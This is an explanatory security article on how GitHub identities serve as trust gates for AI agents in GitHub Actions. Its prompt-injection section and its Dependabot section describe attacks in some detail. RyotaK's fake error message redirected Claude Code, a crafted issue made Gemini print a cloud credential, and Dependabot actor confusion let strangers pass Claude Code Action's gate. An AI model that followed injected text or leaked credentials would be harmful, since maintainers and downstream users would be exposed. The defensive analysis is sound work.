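# Bot and collaborator identity on GitHub as a trust boundary for AI agents

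## Accounts, roles and tokens on GitHub

GitHub is a website where people store software, discuss it and change it together. AI agents now work there too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material and acts on it with tools, for instance by labelling a bug report or editing code. The agent may read text written by anyone on the site, so it needs a rule for whose requests to act on. That rule is usually based on a GitHub identity, either the role an account holds on the project or the name of a bot, meaning any account that software operates. Identity then serves as a trust boundary between the accounts whose requests the agent carries out and all others. How reliable this boundary is depends on how GitHub assigns these identities and what each of them guarantees.

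A repository holds a project's files and their full history. An issue is a page in a repository where someone reports a bug or requests a feature, and others can comment. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone with enough access can merge, or make part of the project. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. People who cannot change the original repository send their pull requests from forks. A workflow is an automated job that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs when an event occurs in a repository, such as the opening of an issue.

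Any GitHub user can normally open an issue or a pull request on a public repository. Projects therefore receive text from strangers by design, and a workflow triggered by new issues will start when a stranger opens one.

### Repository roles

A repository role is the level of access an account has to a repository. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, and each includes the permissions of the role above it in this table.

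| Role | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | View and fork the code, open issues, comment, send pull requests from a fork |
| Triage | Apply labels; close, reopen and assign any issue or pull request; hide comments |
| Write | Push code, merge pull requests, edit anyone's comments, edit and run workflows, change the secrets that workflows use |
| Maintain | Push to protected branches, limit who may interact with the repository |
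| Admin | Decide who has access, set branch protection rules, delete the repository |

Pushing means uploading changes directly to the repository. A protected branch is a line of development, often the main one, with extra rules about who may change it. Secrets are the passwords and keys that GitHub stores for workflows.

GitHub used to offer only read, write and admin roles, so an organisation that wanted to give people more than read access had to let them modify the source code. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) explained this problem and introduced two more roles, triage and maintain. Someone with the triage role can manage the discussion around a project, including closing every open issue and deleting discussion threads, but cannot push, merge or give the approving review that some projects require before a merge.

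People with the triage role can still trigger some workflows. *Poisoning Claude Code*, by the security researcher RyotaK (2026), reproduces the default workflow for Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub Actions. One of the events that start this workflow is the assignment of an issue that mentions the agent. The action then checks that the person has write access before it lets the agent proceed, so the triage role alone is not enough to run the agent.

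Most working developers hold the write role, which Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?* calls their standard permission. Besides changing code, an account with write can change both secrets and the workflows that use them. It can also edit other people's comments, so the name on a comment does not guarantee that the named person wrote the text. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, every account with write can trigger workflows by default, although GitHub is now previewing rules that separate write access from the ability to trigger workflows.

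An agent has good reason to accept requests only from people with at least the write role. They could have made the change themselves, so an agent that pushes code at their request gives them little access they did not already have. This reasoning is weaker if the agent has more access than the person asking, or if it also reads text that person did not write.

### Members and collaborators

A collaborator is an account that someone has given a role on a repository. That role could be triage or admin, so a check that tests only whether an account is a collaborator may let in either.

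Only admins can manage access to a repository. Many repositories belong to an organisation, which is a shared account for a company or project. An organisation's owners have admin access to all of its repositories and can set a base permission that every member receives on them. A member can therefore have write access to a repository without anyone having considered whether that person should.

GitHub's *Adding outside collaborators to repositories in your organization* defines outside collaborators as people who have access to at least one of an organisation's repositories but are not members of the organisation. A repository admin adds them to each repository individually, chooses their level of access, and must add them again to any fork they need. GitHub adds that they cannot join teams, so they never gain a role through one. An outside collaborator can still have more access to a given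 repository than a member does. For example, one with write access can change code that a member with read access cannot.

Repositories under a personal account have only two permission levels, owner and collaborator. GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository* recommends moving the repository to an organisation for finer distinctions.

Some access is not tied to an account. An admin can attach a deploy key to a repository, and anyone who has the private half of the key can then read from the repository and, if the settings allow it, write to it. GitHub warns that the key still works after its holder leaves the organisation.

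### Service accounts and personal access tokens

Software can act on GitHub in three main ways. The simplest is through a service account, which is an ordinary user account that software operates. The software usually authenticates with a personal access token, a long string used in place of a password. An admin grants the account a role as they would for a person, and whoever controls the account creates the token.

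A personal access token can do at most what its account can do. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds. A fine-grained token can access only repositories belonging to a single owner, and its creator can limit it to particular repositories and permissions. A classic token can access every repository its account can, within the broad scopes its creator selects. GitHub calls classic tokens less secure and recommends fine-grained ones, but an outside collaborator can use only a classic token on an organisation's repositories. A project that keeps its service account out of the organisation as a precaution therefore has to give it the broader, classic token.

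Either kind of personal access token can last indefinitely. A fine-grained token may have no expiry date unless the organisation or enterprise sets a maximum lifetime. GitHub removes tokens unused for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that a bot uses daily. GitHub advises developers to use a GitHub App for long-lived integrations.

GitHub displays the account's own username. Even if that name contains the word "bot", GitHub treats the account as an ordinary user. Anyone who obtains the token can act under that name with whatever access the token grants.

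### GitHub Apps and installation tokens

A GitHub App is a registered integration that acts under its own name, which ends in [bot]. It can work independently of any user, and GitHub notes that it doesn't need a service account.

A GitHub App starts with no permissions. Its developer selects which ones to request, such as reading code or writing to issues, and the person who installs the App on an account or organisation sees that list and grants it. If the developer later requests more, the owner of each account that uses the App has to approve the change. Until then, according to GitHub, the installation keeps its old permissions.

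To act on its own behalf, the App identifies itself to GitHub with a signed message and receives an installation token, which expires after one hour. The App can request a token limited to some of its repositories or permissions, but never one that exceeds what the installation allows. A thief who copies an installation token can use it for at most an hour, whereas a stolen personal access token may work for months or years. The thief can keep access for longer by also getting the App's signing key or inducing the App to issue new tokens. GitHub attributes actions taken with an installation token to the App, so the App's name appears in the timeline of an issue it has changed.

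When a request uses an installation token, GitHub checks only the App's permissions. If a stranger's comment prompts the App to push code, GitHub checks whether the App may push and does not consider that the stranger has no role. An App can also act for a user who has authorised it, using a user access token. GitHub then requires both the App and the user to have the necessary permission, so an App with write access can only read when it acts for a user with read-only access. When the App uses this token, its activity can appear under the user's name, so a human name on a comment does not prove that a human typed it.

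### A workflow's own token

GitHub Actions workflows have their own credential, GITHUB_TOKEN. When a project enables Actions, GitHub installs its own App on the repository, and at the start of each job it creates GITHUB_TOKEN as an installation token for that App. Anything the workflow posts with this token appears under the name github-actions[bot].

The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, which GitHub says takes at most six hours on its own machines. On machines that the project supplies, GitHub can keep refreshing the token for up to 24 hours. The workflow file can list the token's permissions. One that RyotaK quotes lists permission to read the code and write to issues. Anyone with write access can edit workflow files and so help decide what the token may do.

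The name github-actions[bot] conveys little about the source of a post, because every workflow that posts with its GITHUB_TOKEN appears under it. A careful release script and a five-line greeting for newcomers share the name, and so does any text that a workflow repeats from a stranger.

An event that a workflow causes with GITHUB_TOKEN does not normally start another workflow, which prevents endless loops. The exceptions are two events designed to start workflows on request. This restriction does not apply to service accounts or other Apps, whose comments and issues can start workflows just as a person's can.

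### Who can have a name that ends in [bot]

Any user can register up to 100 GitHub Apps under a personal account, and the form requires little more than a name, a homepage address and a choice of permissions. The name must be unique across GitHub and cannot match somebody else's existing account, which prevents exact copies of a well-known App's name. Beyond that, the [bot] suffix shows only that somebody registered an App.

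The `[bot]` ending on an App's name does not show that a project's admins have approved the App or even heard of it. An App receives its permissions on a repository only when someone in charge of the account that owns it installs the App. But RyotaK found that an App can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, much as any user can. The GitHub documentation that RyotaK cites mentions only an implicit permission to read public material on a user's behalf, so the wider claim rests on RyotaK's own test. The support for it is solid, since Anthropic accepted the resulting flaw in Claude Code Action as a vulnerability and fixed it.

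### OpenID Connect tokens

Workflows often need to use a service outside GitHub, such as a cloud provider. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* explains that developers traditionally create a password or key at the provider and store a copy on GitHub as a secret. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another, makes the stored copy unnecessary.

A workflow with the right permission can request an OIDC token from GitHub, a signed statement about the running job. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the token's contents, which include the repository, the workflow file and its exact version, the event that started the run, the account that initiated it, and the token's expiry time. An outside service that receives the token verifies GitHub's signature, compares the contents with conditions its customer has set, and issues a short-lived credential if they match.

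The field that a provider usually checks previously identified a repository, by default, only by its name and its owner's name. If one owner gave up a name and another took it, the new owner's workflows could produce the same value as the old owner's. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, GitHub adds permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository. Older repositories keep the previous format unless someone opts in, or renames or transfers the repository.

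An OIDC token is good evidence of which workflow is running, but it contains nothing about the text that the workflow has read. If hostile text misleads an agent during a legitimate job, the token is still genuine. This matters because the token can be exchanged for powerful credentials. In the set-up that RyotaK examined, Claude Code Action sends its OIDC token to Anthropic's server and receives an installation token with write access to the code.

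### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In one of RyotaK's tests, the description of an issue resembled an error message. Claude Code treated this as a failure to read the issue and followed the directions in the description to recover.

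RyotaK considers prompt injection an unsolved problem, and reports sending Anthropic around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. That count comes from one researcher and covers one product, but it helps explain why projects rely so heavily on identity. A project that cannot rely on the agent to resist hostile text can at least try to control whose text reaches it. Untrusted text here means text that someone without write access could have written or influenced.

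A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority for a person who lacks it. Suppose a simple bot with no AI has the write role and merges a pull request whenever someone asks it to in a comment. If a stranger with no role asks it to merge their change, GitHub checks that the bot may merge, and the change enters the project. That check is correct, but nothing checks whether the stranger has permission to merge. Prompt injection can exploit, in the same way, an agent whose developers never meant it to take requests from strangers.

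Suppose a maintainer reads a stranger's bug report, finds it reasonable and asks an agent in a comment to fix the bug. GitHub records the maintainer as the actor, the account that caused the run, but the stranger wrote the report that the agent will read. The agent will push its fix with an installation token, whose permissions an organisation owner may have approved a year earlier for a different task. Checking the maintainer's role therefore covers only who caused the run, not who wrote the text or what the agent may do.

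## How a workflow decides whom to trust

A project that runs an agent in GitHub Actions needs a gate, a check that determines whether an event may start the agent. The developer can write the gate as a condition in the workflow file. According to GitHub's *Available contexts*, GitHub evaluates the condition itself and sends the job to a machine only if it is true. The developer can also put the gate in the action, the packaged program that the workflow runs, in which case the check happens after the job has started. Either way, the developer must choose which piece of identity data to test. GitHub supplies many, including several that look interchangeable but prove different things.

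### The account that caused the run

`github.actor` is the username of the account that triggered the initial workflow run. The variable is convenient because its name is the same for every kind of event. It proves only that this account did something that started the workflow, such as opening an issue, adding a label or editing a comment.

`github.triggering_actor` is the account that started the current run, and it differs from `github.actor` only when somebody re-runs a workflow. Suppose Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies, opens a pull request, the workflow fails, and a maintainer re-runs it. `github.actor` is still `dependabot[bot]`, but `github.triggering_actor` is now the maintainer. The re-run uses the privileges of `github.actor`, so it has no more access than the original run.

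This rule dates from July 2022. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) explained that privileges had until then come from whoever triggered the re-run, which in this example would have been the maintainer. A gate that tests `github.triggering_actor` brings back part of the old problem, because it rejects the first run but accepts the maintainer's re-run of the same pull request. Under the 2022 rule, if an admin caused the original run, a re-run also keeps the admin's privileges, no matter who starts it.

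GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* notes that the "pushed by" label on a run shows the account that pushed, not the author of the code. If someone pushes with a deploy key, the label shows the admin who verified the key when it was added to the repository. A machine that holds the key can therefore appear under the name of a human admin.

### The author of a pull request, comment or commit

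The actor often did not write what the workflow reads. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, warns that an attacker who gets a trusted bot to make a change may pass a gate based on `github.actor`. Researchers have shown this by making Dependabot appear to have written someone else's change.

zizmor, a program that scans workflow files for security mistakes, reports comparisons between the actor and a bot's name as a high-severity problem. It treats `github.triggering_actor` and the sender of a pull request event in the same way. As a repair it substitutes the author of the item that the event concerns: the pull request's author for a pull request, the comment's author for a comment. Each event stores its author in a different field, so zizmor offers the repair only if the workflow has a single triggering event. A developer whose workflow responds to four events has to write four tests,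 which may explain why `github.actor` remains tempting.

The author field reliably identifies the account that opened the pull request or posted the comment, but someone else may have edited the text since. Workflows can start on edits as well as on new comments, and after an edit the actor is the editor while the author field still names the original poster. Checking the author of one comment also doesn't show whether the rest of the discussion the agent reads comes from trusted accounts. GitHub Agentic Workflows addresses this gap by filtering what an agent reads by its author.

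The author name on a git commit is much weaker evidence than the account that opened the pull request, which had to sign in to GitHub. Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, requires no sign-in and records whatever name and email address the committer has put in their settings. A stranger can make a commit in a maintainer's name, or in Dependabot's, and send it from a fork, so a gate should never rely on the author name alone.

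### Bot names, account numbers and account types

Anyone can get a name ending in [bot] by registering a GitHub App, but Claude Code Action and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Action, both contained code that trusted any such name. Comparing the full name is stricter, but an account can give up its name and someone else may then take it.

A numeric account ID avoids the problem of reused names. GitHub provides the actor's ID as `github.actor_id`, which identifies exactly one account. But the actor did not necessarily write the text, so the ID is no better than the name as proof of authorship. zizmor therefore reports checks that compare `github.actor_id` with the known IDs of Dependabot and Renovate, another bot that updates dependencies. Its list also includes Dependabot's integration ID, which developers sometimes confuse with its account ID.

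GitHub's event data also gives the sender's account type, which is "Bot" for a GitHub App and "User" for an ordinary account, including a service account. A gate that excludes "Bot" senders to keep automation out therefore still lets service accounts through. Allowing all "Bot" senders would let in any App, including one registered by a stranger.

### Author association

None of the data described so far shows what access an account has. Author association appears to show this. It is a label GitHub attaches to the author of an issue, pull request or comment, and a condition in the workflow file can read it without another request to GitHub.

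GitHub defines the `author_association` values as follows. OWNER means the author owns the repository, MEMBER means they belong to the organisation that owns it, and COLLABORATOR means they have been invited to collaborate on it. CONTRIBUTOR means they have previously committed to the repository, and one accepted spelling correction would be enough to qualify. FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR means they have not committed to the repository before, and FIRST_TIMER means they have not committed anywhere on GitHub. MANNEQUIN is a placeholder for an unclaimed user, and NONE means the author has no association with the repository.

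COLLABORATOR does not imply write access on an organisation's repository. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* lists five access levels that an admin can give a collaborator, including read and triage, and the page's sample request grants triage. Write is the default, so many collaborators have it, but the label is the same at every level. In practice, COLLABORATOR implies write access only on a repository under a personal account, where all collaborators have the same level.

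MEMBER means only that a user belongs to the organisation, so it does not imply write access either. In a company with a base permission of read, a new employee in an unrelated department has the label MEMBER on every public repository the company owns.

The label can also understate an author's role. rwgk (2026), a developer maintaining a check on pull requests, reported in April that the event data gave CONTRIBUTOR for pull requests from forks even when the author was an organisation member with the maintain role. This is a single report, and GitHub's definitions don't explain it. If it holds generally, a gate that requires MEMBER would block some of a project's own maintainers, who might then loosen it.

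### The permission API

A workflow can check an account's access more directly by requesting the user's permission on a repository through GitHub's API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to GitHub. The API returns the highest role the user holds, whether it was granted directly, through a team, or by the organisation or enterprise.

The reply reports the user's access in two fields, which can differ. The older one, `permission`, has only four possible values: admin, write, read and none. It reports maintain as write and triage as read, even though GitHub added both roles to this API in April 2020 (*Expanding REST API support for triage and maintain roles*, 2020). The field `role_name` gives the actual role, including any custom role that an organisation has defined.

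This mapping has caused errors. In *scripts*, a correction to the Zephyr operating system's code, Ioannidis explained that a script had wrongly flagged people with the triage role because its software library returned only the older field, which did not distinguish them from people with the read role.

For an agent that can push code, though, the older field is a good basis for a gate. A gate that accepts only write and admin correctly passes the maintain role and rejects the triage role. A gate that requires `role_name` to equal "write" would reject maintainers and admins, so the developer would have to list every acceptable role, including custom ones. `role_name` is better when the difference between triage and read matters, as it did for Zephyr.

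A workflow should not treat a reported permission of "read" as a sign of trust. In a second change, in May, rwgk (2026) noted that the API can report read for any GitHub user on public repositories, and stopped treating it as evidence that the author was a collaborator. The revised check still accepts triage, and it accepts MEMBER whatever access the member has. That may suit a check on which files a pull request touches, but it is too permissive for an agent with write access. A separate GitHub API request reports whether someone is a collaborator but not their permission level, and it counts members who have access only through the organisation's default permission.

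Unlike author association, the permission API requires a token with elevated access. jvt.me's *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?* (2025) reports that GitHub rejected the request when it was made without push access to the repository. rwgk's workflow also needed a token with write access to the code to make the request. The gate therefore holds a powerful token before it has checked who caused the event. A developer can contain the risk by running the check in a separate job, so that the agent's token can have fewer permissions.

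### Which events run with secrets

How strict a gate needs to be depends partly on what the workflow can access. GitHub gives some workflows secrets and a token with write access even when an outsider triggers them, and withholds both from others, depending mainly on whose copy of the workflow file it runs.

For a `pull_request` event, GitHub runs the version of the workflow file that would result from merging the pull request. If the pull request comes from a fork, a stranger may have rewritten that file. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that GitHub therefore provides a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. On a public repository, someone with write access may also have to approve a first-time contributor's run.

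For `issues` and `issue_comment` events, GitHub runs the workflow file from the project's default branch, which a stranger cannot change. These workflows can access secrets no matter who triggered them. Comments on pull requests also count as `issue_comment` events, so a stranger can start such a workflow from an issue or a pull request.

The `pull_request_target` event fires on the same activity as `pull_request`, but uses the workflow file from the default branch. GitHub designed it for jobs such as labelling pull requests from forks. Its workflows have access to secrets and can have a token with write access.

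Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* adds discussions and discussion comments to the events that outsiders can trigger and that run with access to secrets. It also adds `pull_request_review_comment`, the event for comments on particular lines of a pull request. GitHub's documentation contradicts Wiz on that event and puts it, together with `pull_request_review`, under the same restrictions as `pull_request` when the change comes from a fork. GitHub's account is more convincing because it explains that these events, like `pull_request`, run a workflow file that the outsider may control.

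GitHub makes a similar distinction in its rules for the cache, where workflows store files for later runs to reuse. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) lists seven events whose workflows can still write to the default branch's cache, including pushes, schedules and manual starts. Issues, comments and `pull_request_target` are not on the list.

GitHub also restricts workflow runs triggered by Dependabot, although Dependabot's pull requests do not come from a fork. For `pull_request`, `push` and several other events, these runs get a read-only token by default and a separate set of secrets. `issue_comment` is not one of these events, so a project cannot assume that the same limits apply when Dependabot posts a comment.

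These rules make it hard to have an agent review outside contributions, because the agent usually needs a key to reach its language model, and a workflow that starts on `pull_request` from a fork does not receive it. GitHub says developers often choose `pull_request_target` because they want access to secrets. GitHub considers this event safe by default because no code from the fork runs, and it traces many compromises to developers whose workflows then downloaded and ran that code. This default protects an agent less, because a stranger's text can redirect the agent through prompt injection even if the workflow never runs the stranger's code.

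From December 2, 2026, GitHub will block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*). This is a month later than GitHub had planned. Private and internal repositories are unaffected. The default block covers no other event, so an agent that starts on issues or ordinary comments will depend on its gate as much as before.

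### Wiz's comparison of AI actions

Wiz, a cloud security company, examined which AI actions check the access of the person who triggers them and which leave that to the project. It found a built-in check in two, Claude Code Action and Codex Action, both of which require write access by default. Wiz counted Claude Code Action in more than 12,000 public workflows.

Five others had no such check:

- AI Inference, GitHub's own action for sending text to a model
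- Claude Code Security Review, from Anthropic
- Run Gemini CLI, from Google
- PR-Agent, from Qodo
- AI PR Reviewer, from CodeRabbit

Anthropic appears among both those with a check and those without one, so a developer cannot tell from the company's name whether there is a check. Wiz calls the lack of a check a design choice rather than a bug, but points out that it leaves the decision to workflow authors who may not understand the consequences.

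A missing gate exposes far more with Run Gemini CLI than with AI Inference. According to Wiz's summary of default tools, Run Gemini CLI can write files, push code, open pull requests and make limited use of a command line. AI Inference cannot write files, push code or use a command line, although it can create pull requests through an added tool connection. Wiz tested a workflow in which Gemini sorted new issues and the same job had stored a Google Cloud credential in a local file. Wiz wrote an issue that led Gemini to print the credential in the workflow's log.

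For actions without a built-in check, Wiz recommends filtering comment-triggered workflows so that the agent starts only if the comment's author association is OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR. This filter would keep out ordinary strangers, and it needs no API request or token. Adding it to an open workflow is a clear improvement.

Wiz's filter for workflow authors does not establish that a user has write access. Under GitHub's definitions, it admits collaborators with the triage or read role and organisation members who can only read the code. This falls short of Wiz's own advice to the makers of actions, which is that people without write access should not, by default, be able to supply input to a model. The filter is adequate if the organisation gives every member and collaborator write access, or if the agent can do no more than a triage collaborator could. If the agent pushes code, the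 project should also use the permission API to check the user's access.

The filter works only for events that include a comment, because it reads the author's association from the comment. The event data for a newly opened issue has no comment, and GitHub treats the missing value as an empty string. That string is not on Wiz's list, so a developer who copied the filter into a workflow for new issues would block everyone who opened one, including the owner. This is inconvenient but safe. A filter that rejected only authors whose association is NONE would be dangerous, because an empty string is not NONE and every new issue would start the agent.

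### Five accounts and four checks

In this example, a public repository belongs to an organisation and uses an agent that can push code. Five accounts each post a comment: a maintainer who is a member of the organisation and has the maintain role, a triage collaborator from outside the organisation, a member with only read access, Dependabot, and a GitHub App that a stranger registered and nobody at the project has installed.

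| Account | Name ends in [bot] | Name is dependabot[bot] | Association is OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR | `permission` is write or admin | Should it start the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Triage collaborator | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | No |
| Member with read access | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | No |
| Dependabot | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Only if the project has a specific job for it |
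| Stranger's GitHub App | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |

The permission API classifies all three people correctly, and the association filter classifies one correctly. Neither check admits Dependabot, which is not an invited collaborator or a member of the organisation. The permission API reports the roles of people and service accounts, but an App gets its permissions from its installation, so even an App that the project installed and trusts would need a separate exception.

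A project might want that exception so its agent can review Dependabot's updates. Accepting only `dependabot[bot]`, rather than every name that ends in `[bot]`, keeps out the stranger's App. But a check on `github.actor` still passes whenever Dependabot caused the event, even if someone else opened the pull request. For an agent that starts on pull requests, the project can instead check the pull request author's name, as zizmor proposes, and give the agent a read-only token for the review.

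## Dependabot as the apparent author of someone else's change

Most software relies on dependencies, which are packages that other people write and publish. Dependabot, a GitHub App that GitHub runs, scans a repository for outdated dependencies. When it finds one, it creates a branch (a separate line of development), changes the version there and opens a pull request. Some of these updates fix known vulnerabilities, so a project has good reason to merge them quickly.

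BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* points out that approving every update by hand is tedious. Many teams have written workflows that merge Dependabot's pull requests automatically, and GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* provides samples that label, approve and merge them. Other projects skip some of their usual workflows for Dependabot, often because those workflows fail with the limited token that Dependabot's runs receive.

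All of this automation has to recognise Dependabot. The sample workflows in GitHub's documentation for a server version it discontinued in January 2024 did this by testing whether `github.actor` was `dependabot[bot]`. They ran on `pull_request`, where a pull request from a fork gets a read-only token, so an outsider who passed the test could not have merged anything. The same test is much more dangerous on `pull_request_target`, where a pull request from a fork can start a workflow with write access and secrets.

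### Why the actor test fails

`github.actor` names only the account that triggered the latest event, so the test for Dependabot can pass even when someone else wrote the change. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, published by the security company Synacktiv, showed that an outsider can make Dependabot trigger that event.

Dependabot takes requests from people who control the repository where it is working, so a stranger can direct it in their own fork. The branch Dependabot creates there starts from the fork's code, which can include anything the stranger has added. If the stranger opens a pull request from that branch to the original project, Dependabot's next push to the branch also updates the pull request. The original project's workflow then runs again with Dependabot as the actor, although the code is the stranger's.

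Dependabot needs no special access to the original project for this to work, because the project's own workflow provides the write access and relies on Dependabot only for a trusted name.

Vincent began with a workflow that Synacktiv's scanner octoscan had flagged in Homebrew, a package manager. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target` and downloaded code from the pull request, but it required the pull request's author to be Dependabot. Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in a repository he did not control, so he could not pass the check.

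The workflow in Spring Security, which handles login and access control in Java applications, checked the actor instead and merged pull requests using a token stored as a secret. Vincent reproduced the attack on a copy of the repository and got a test file merged into the copy's main branch. He found the same flaw in Spring Session, a related Java project, and in tRPC, a TypeScript library. All three are open-source libraries, so a malicious change could have spread into other developers' software. All three projects fixed the flaw.

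According to BoostSecurity, attackers also used this technique in December 2024 against Kong, a company that makes software for managing network traffic. Kong's own account, *December 2024 Unauthorized Kong Ingress Controller 3.4.0 Build*, by Pillai, Morellato and colleagues, attributes the attack to "Dependabot actor confusion" in a workflow on an unused branch. The attacker stole secrets and used them to publish a version of Kong's software containing a cryptominer, a program that uses other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Users downloaded it 202 times. Kong found no other malicious code in it, according to The Stack's *Kong urges action after Docker account compromised, malware uploaded*.

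GitHub now takes the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the default branch, which stops attacks through old workflows on forgotten branches, as Security Horror's *github actions as attackers playground* (2026) notes. The change does not help a project whose default branch has the faulty test.

### BoostSecurity's extension

BoostSecurity's researchers showed that an attacker could run commands in some workflows, as well as merge a change. These workflows insert the name of the pull request's branch into a command, so a maliciously chosen name can run commands of its own. The researchers found two ways to make Dependabot push to a branch whose name the attacker had chosen, although its fixed format for branch names had seemed to prevent this. One relied on a comment asking Dependabot to merge its pull request, and stopped working when GitHub removed support for that request on 27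 January 2026. BoostSecurity says the other still works.

BoostSecurity also described an attack by someone who has write access but cannot push to a protected branch. Projects often exempt Dependabot from branch protection so that its updates can merge automatically. The attacker could add code to one of Dependabot's branches and ask Dependabot to merge it. This attack relied on the same request to merge, so it no longer works either. BoostSecurity's advice to protect Dependabot's branches as strictly as the main branch is still useful, because a project's own merging workflow could also merge the attacker's code.

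BoostSecurity says Dependabot appeals to attackers because projects trust it, anyone can control it indirectly, and teams want to automate it. Any other public GitHub App with those properties could be open to the same attack.

A test that excludes Dependabot can also be exploited. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* suggests skipping a workflow when the actor is Dependabot. In *Dependabot Actions troubleshooting suggestions might be insecure*, Marcono1234 (2025) warned GitHub that outsiders could use this to avoid certain workflows, and tentatively proposed testing the pull request's author instead. The reasoning follows directly from Vincent's work. Skipping a security scan could leave a reviewer without a warning, although it does not merge the code.

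### The same flaw in AI actions

Claude Code Action rejects bots by default. Anthropic's *Security* explains that a project can admit particular bots, or all of them, through the `allowed_bots` setting. A project that wants Claude to review dependency updates therefore has a reason to add Dependabot.

Wiz found several workflows that had done so in projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. It then applied BoostSecurity's work to the action and published logs of two consecutive runs. The action rejected the first, whose actor was a person's account, and accepted the second, whose actor was Dependabot.

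The action checked the identity of the wrong participant. Wiz describes this as a failure of comparing names as text, but a more exact comparison would not have helped, because Dependabot really was the actor and its numeric account ID would also have matched.

An automatic merging workflow accepts the stranger's code as soon as the test passes, whereas an agent first reads the pull request, and the stranger still needs a successful prompt injection to make it do something harmful. Wiz's logs show that the gate opened, but not that an agent then caused damage. Still, passing the gate removes a project's main protection against hostile text, and Wiz lists writing files and pushing code among Claude Code Action's default abilities.

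Wiz and BoostSecurity disagree about which events are vulnerable. Wiz lists `pull_request`, `pull_request_target`, comments on lines of code and ordinary comments. BoostSecurity's guidance says an outsider cannot use Dependabot to trigger `pull_request` or `issue_comment` from a fork, although a table in the same article lists `pull_request` as possible. Both include `pull_request_target`, which is also the event Vincent's examples use. The evidence for ordinary comments is weaker, since Wiz doesn't explain how an outsider would get Dependabot to comment in someone else's repository.

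OpenAI changed Codex Action after Wiz's research. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Codex Action* described a setting, `allow-bots`, that was off by default and let any bot, including Dependabot, skip the check for write access. The revised description limits `allow-bots` to `github-actions[bot]` and requires a project to name any other bot, including Dependabot, in a separate list, `allow-bot-users`.

The new list was available by 22 May 2026, when the guide *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (Vaughan, 2026) included it. A project can still add Dependabot to the list. If the action compares the list with the actor, as the old code did, the same problem will return. OpenAI's change prevents a project from trusting Dependabot by accident, but it may not protect one that does so deliberately.

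According to Wiz, Anthropic revised its documentation to make clear that the bots a project allows do not need write access. The revision explains the risk of the setting but does not change what the action checks.

### Checking the pull request's author

The most direct fix is to check the pull request's author, as zizmor's *Audit Rules* recommends and GitHub's current sample workflows do. When Dependabot later pushes to the pull request, the actor changes, but the stranger is still listed as the author.

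A project can add a second condition that rejects pull requests from forks. Dependabot works on a branch in the project's own repository, so this does not block its real updates. zizmor and BoostSecurity both include this condition in their corrected examples.

zizmor also passes on GitHub's advice not to use `pull_request_target` for automatic merging. With `pull_request`, the read-only token for forks makes a mistake in the condition less serious. Dependabot's own pull requests start with a read-only token too, but the workflow file can grant them the permissions they need to merge.

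For an AI action, the project can put the author test in the workflow file as well as listing Dependabot in the action's settings. GitHub then evaluates the test before the agent starts. The test has to cover every event that can start the workflow.

Someone with write access can add commits to a pull request that Dependabot opened, and the author field will still name Dependabot, so the author test does not establish who wrote every commit. For this reason, BoostSecurity lists the field as probably safe except on updates to an existing pull request. Its own sample workflow does run on updates, but it also rejects pull requests from forks. This keeps outsiders out but still trusts everyone who can push to the repository.

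### Verifying the commits

A commit signature is cryptographic proof of which account made a commit, so signatures can show whether anyone other than Dependabot has added one. GitHub has signed bots' commits by default since 2019, as Hutchings (2019), then a product manager at GitHub, announced.

GitHub's *dependabot/fetch-metadata* action reads the details of an update, such as which package it changes. By default, it returns them only if Dependabot opened the pull request and made every commit in it. If the action finds no details, it fails, which normally stops the job before any merge. Vincent often found workflows that tested `github.actor` but were protected because they also ran this action.

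Developers can turn off the signature check with one setting, or both the signature and author checks with another. GitHub requires developers to turn off the signature check on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the new package version is safe. If an attacker takes over a package and publishes a malicious release, Dependabot may propose it in a correctly signed commit. zizmor recommends waiting seven days before updating, instead of Dependabot's default of three, so that the package's maintainers or others have time to notice. An AI agent that reviews the update may read code or release notes from that package, so even a genuine Dependabot pull request can expose it to untrusted text.

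### Limiting the token

In December 2021, GitHub extended its restriction on the token and secrets available to workflow runs that Dependabot triggers, to keep potentially malicious code out of privileged workflows (GitHub, 2021).

For `pull_request_target`, however, GitHub applies the restriction only when Dependabot created the branch that the pull request would merge into. Dependabot does not create a project's main branch, so the stranger's pull request can still reach a privileged workflow. Vincent's test merge succeeded in 2024, more than two years after GitHub introduced the rule.

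Developers can also remove the restriction where it does apply. GitHub's troubleshooting guide suggests giving the token more permissions, or using `pull_request_target` because it "does not have these limitations". Either change helps legitimate automation work but makes it more important to check the author reliably.

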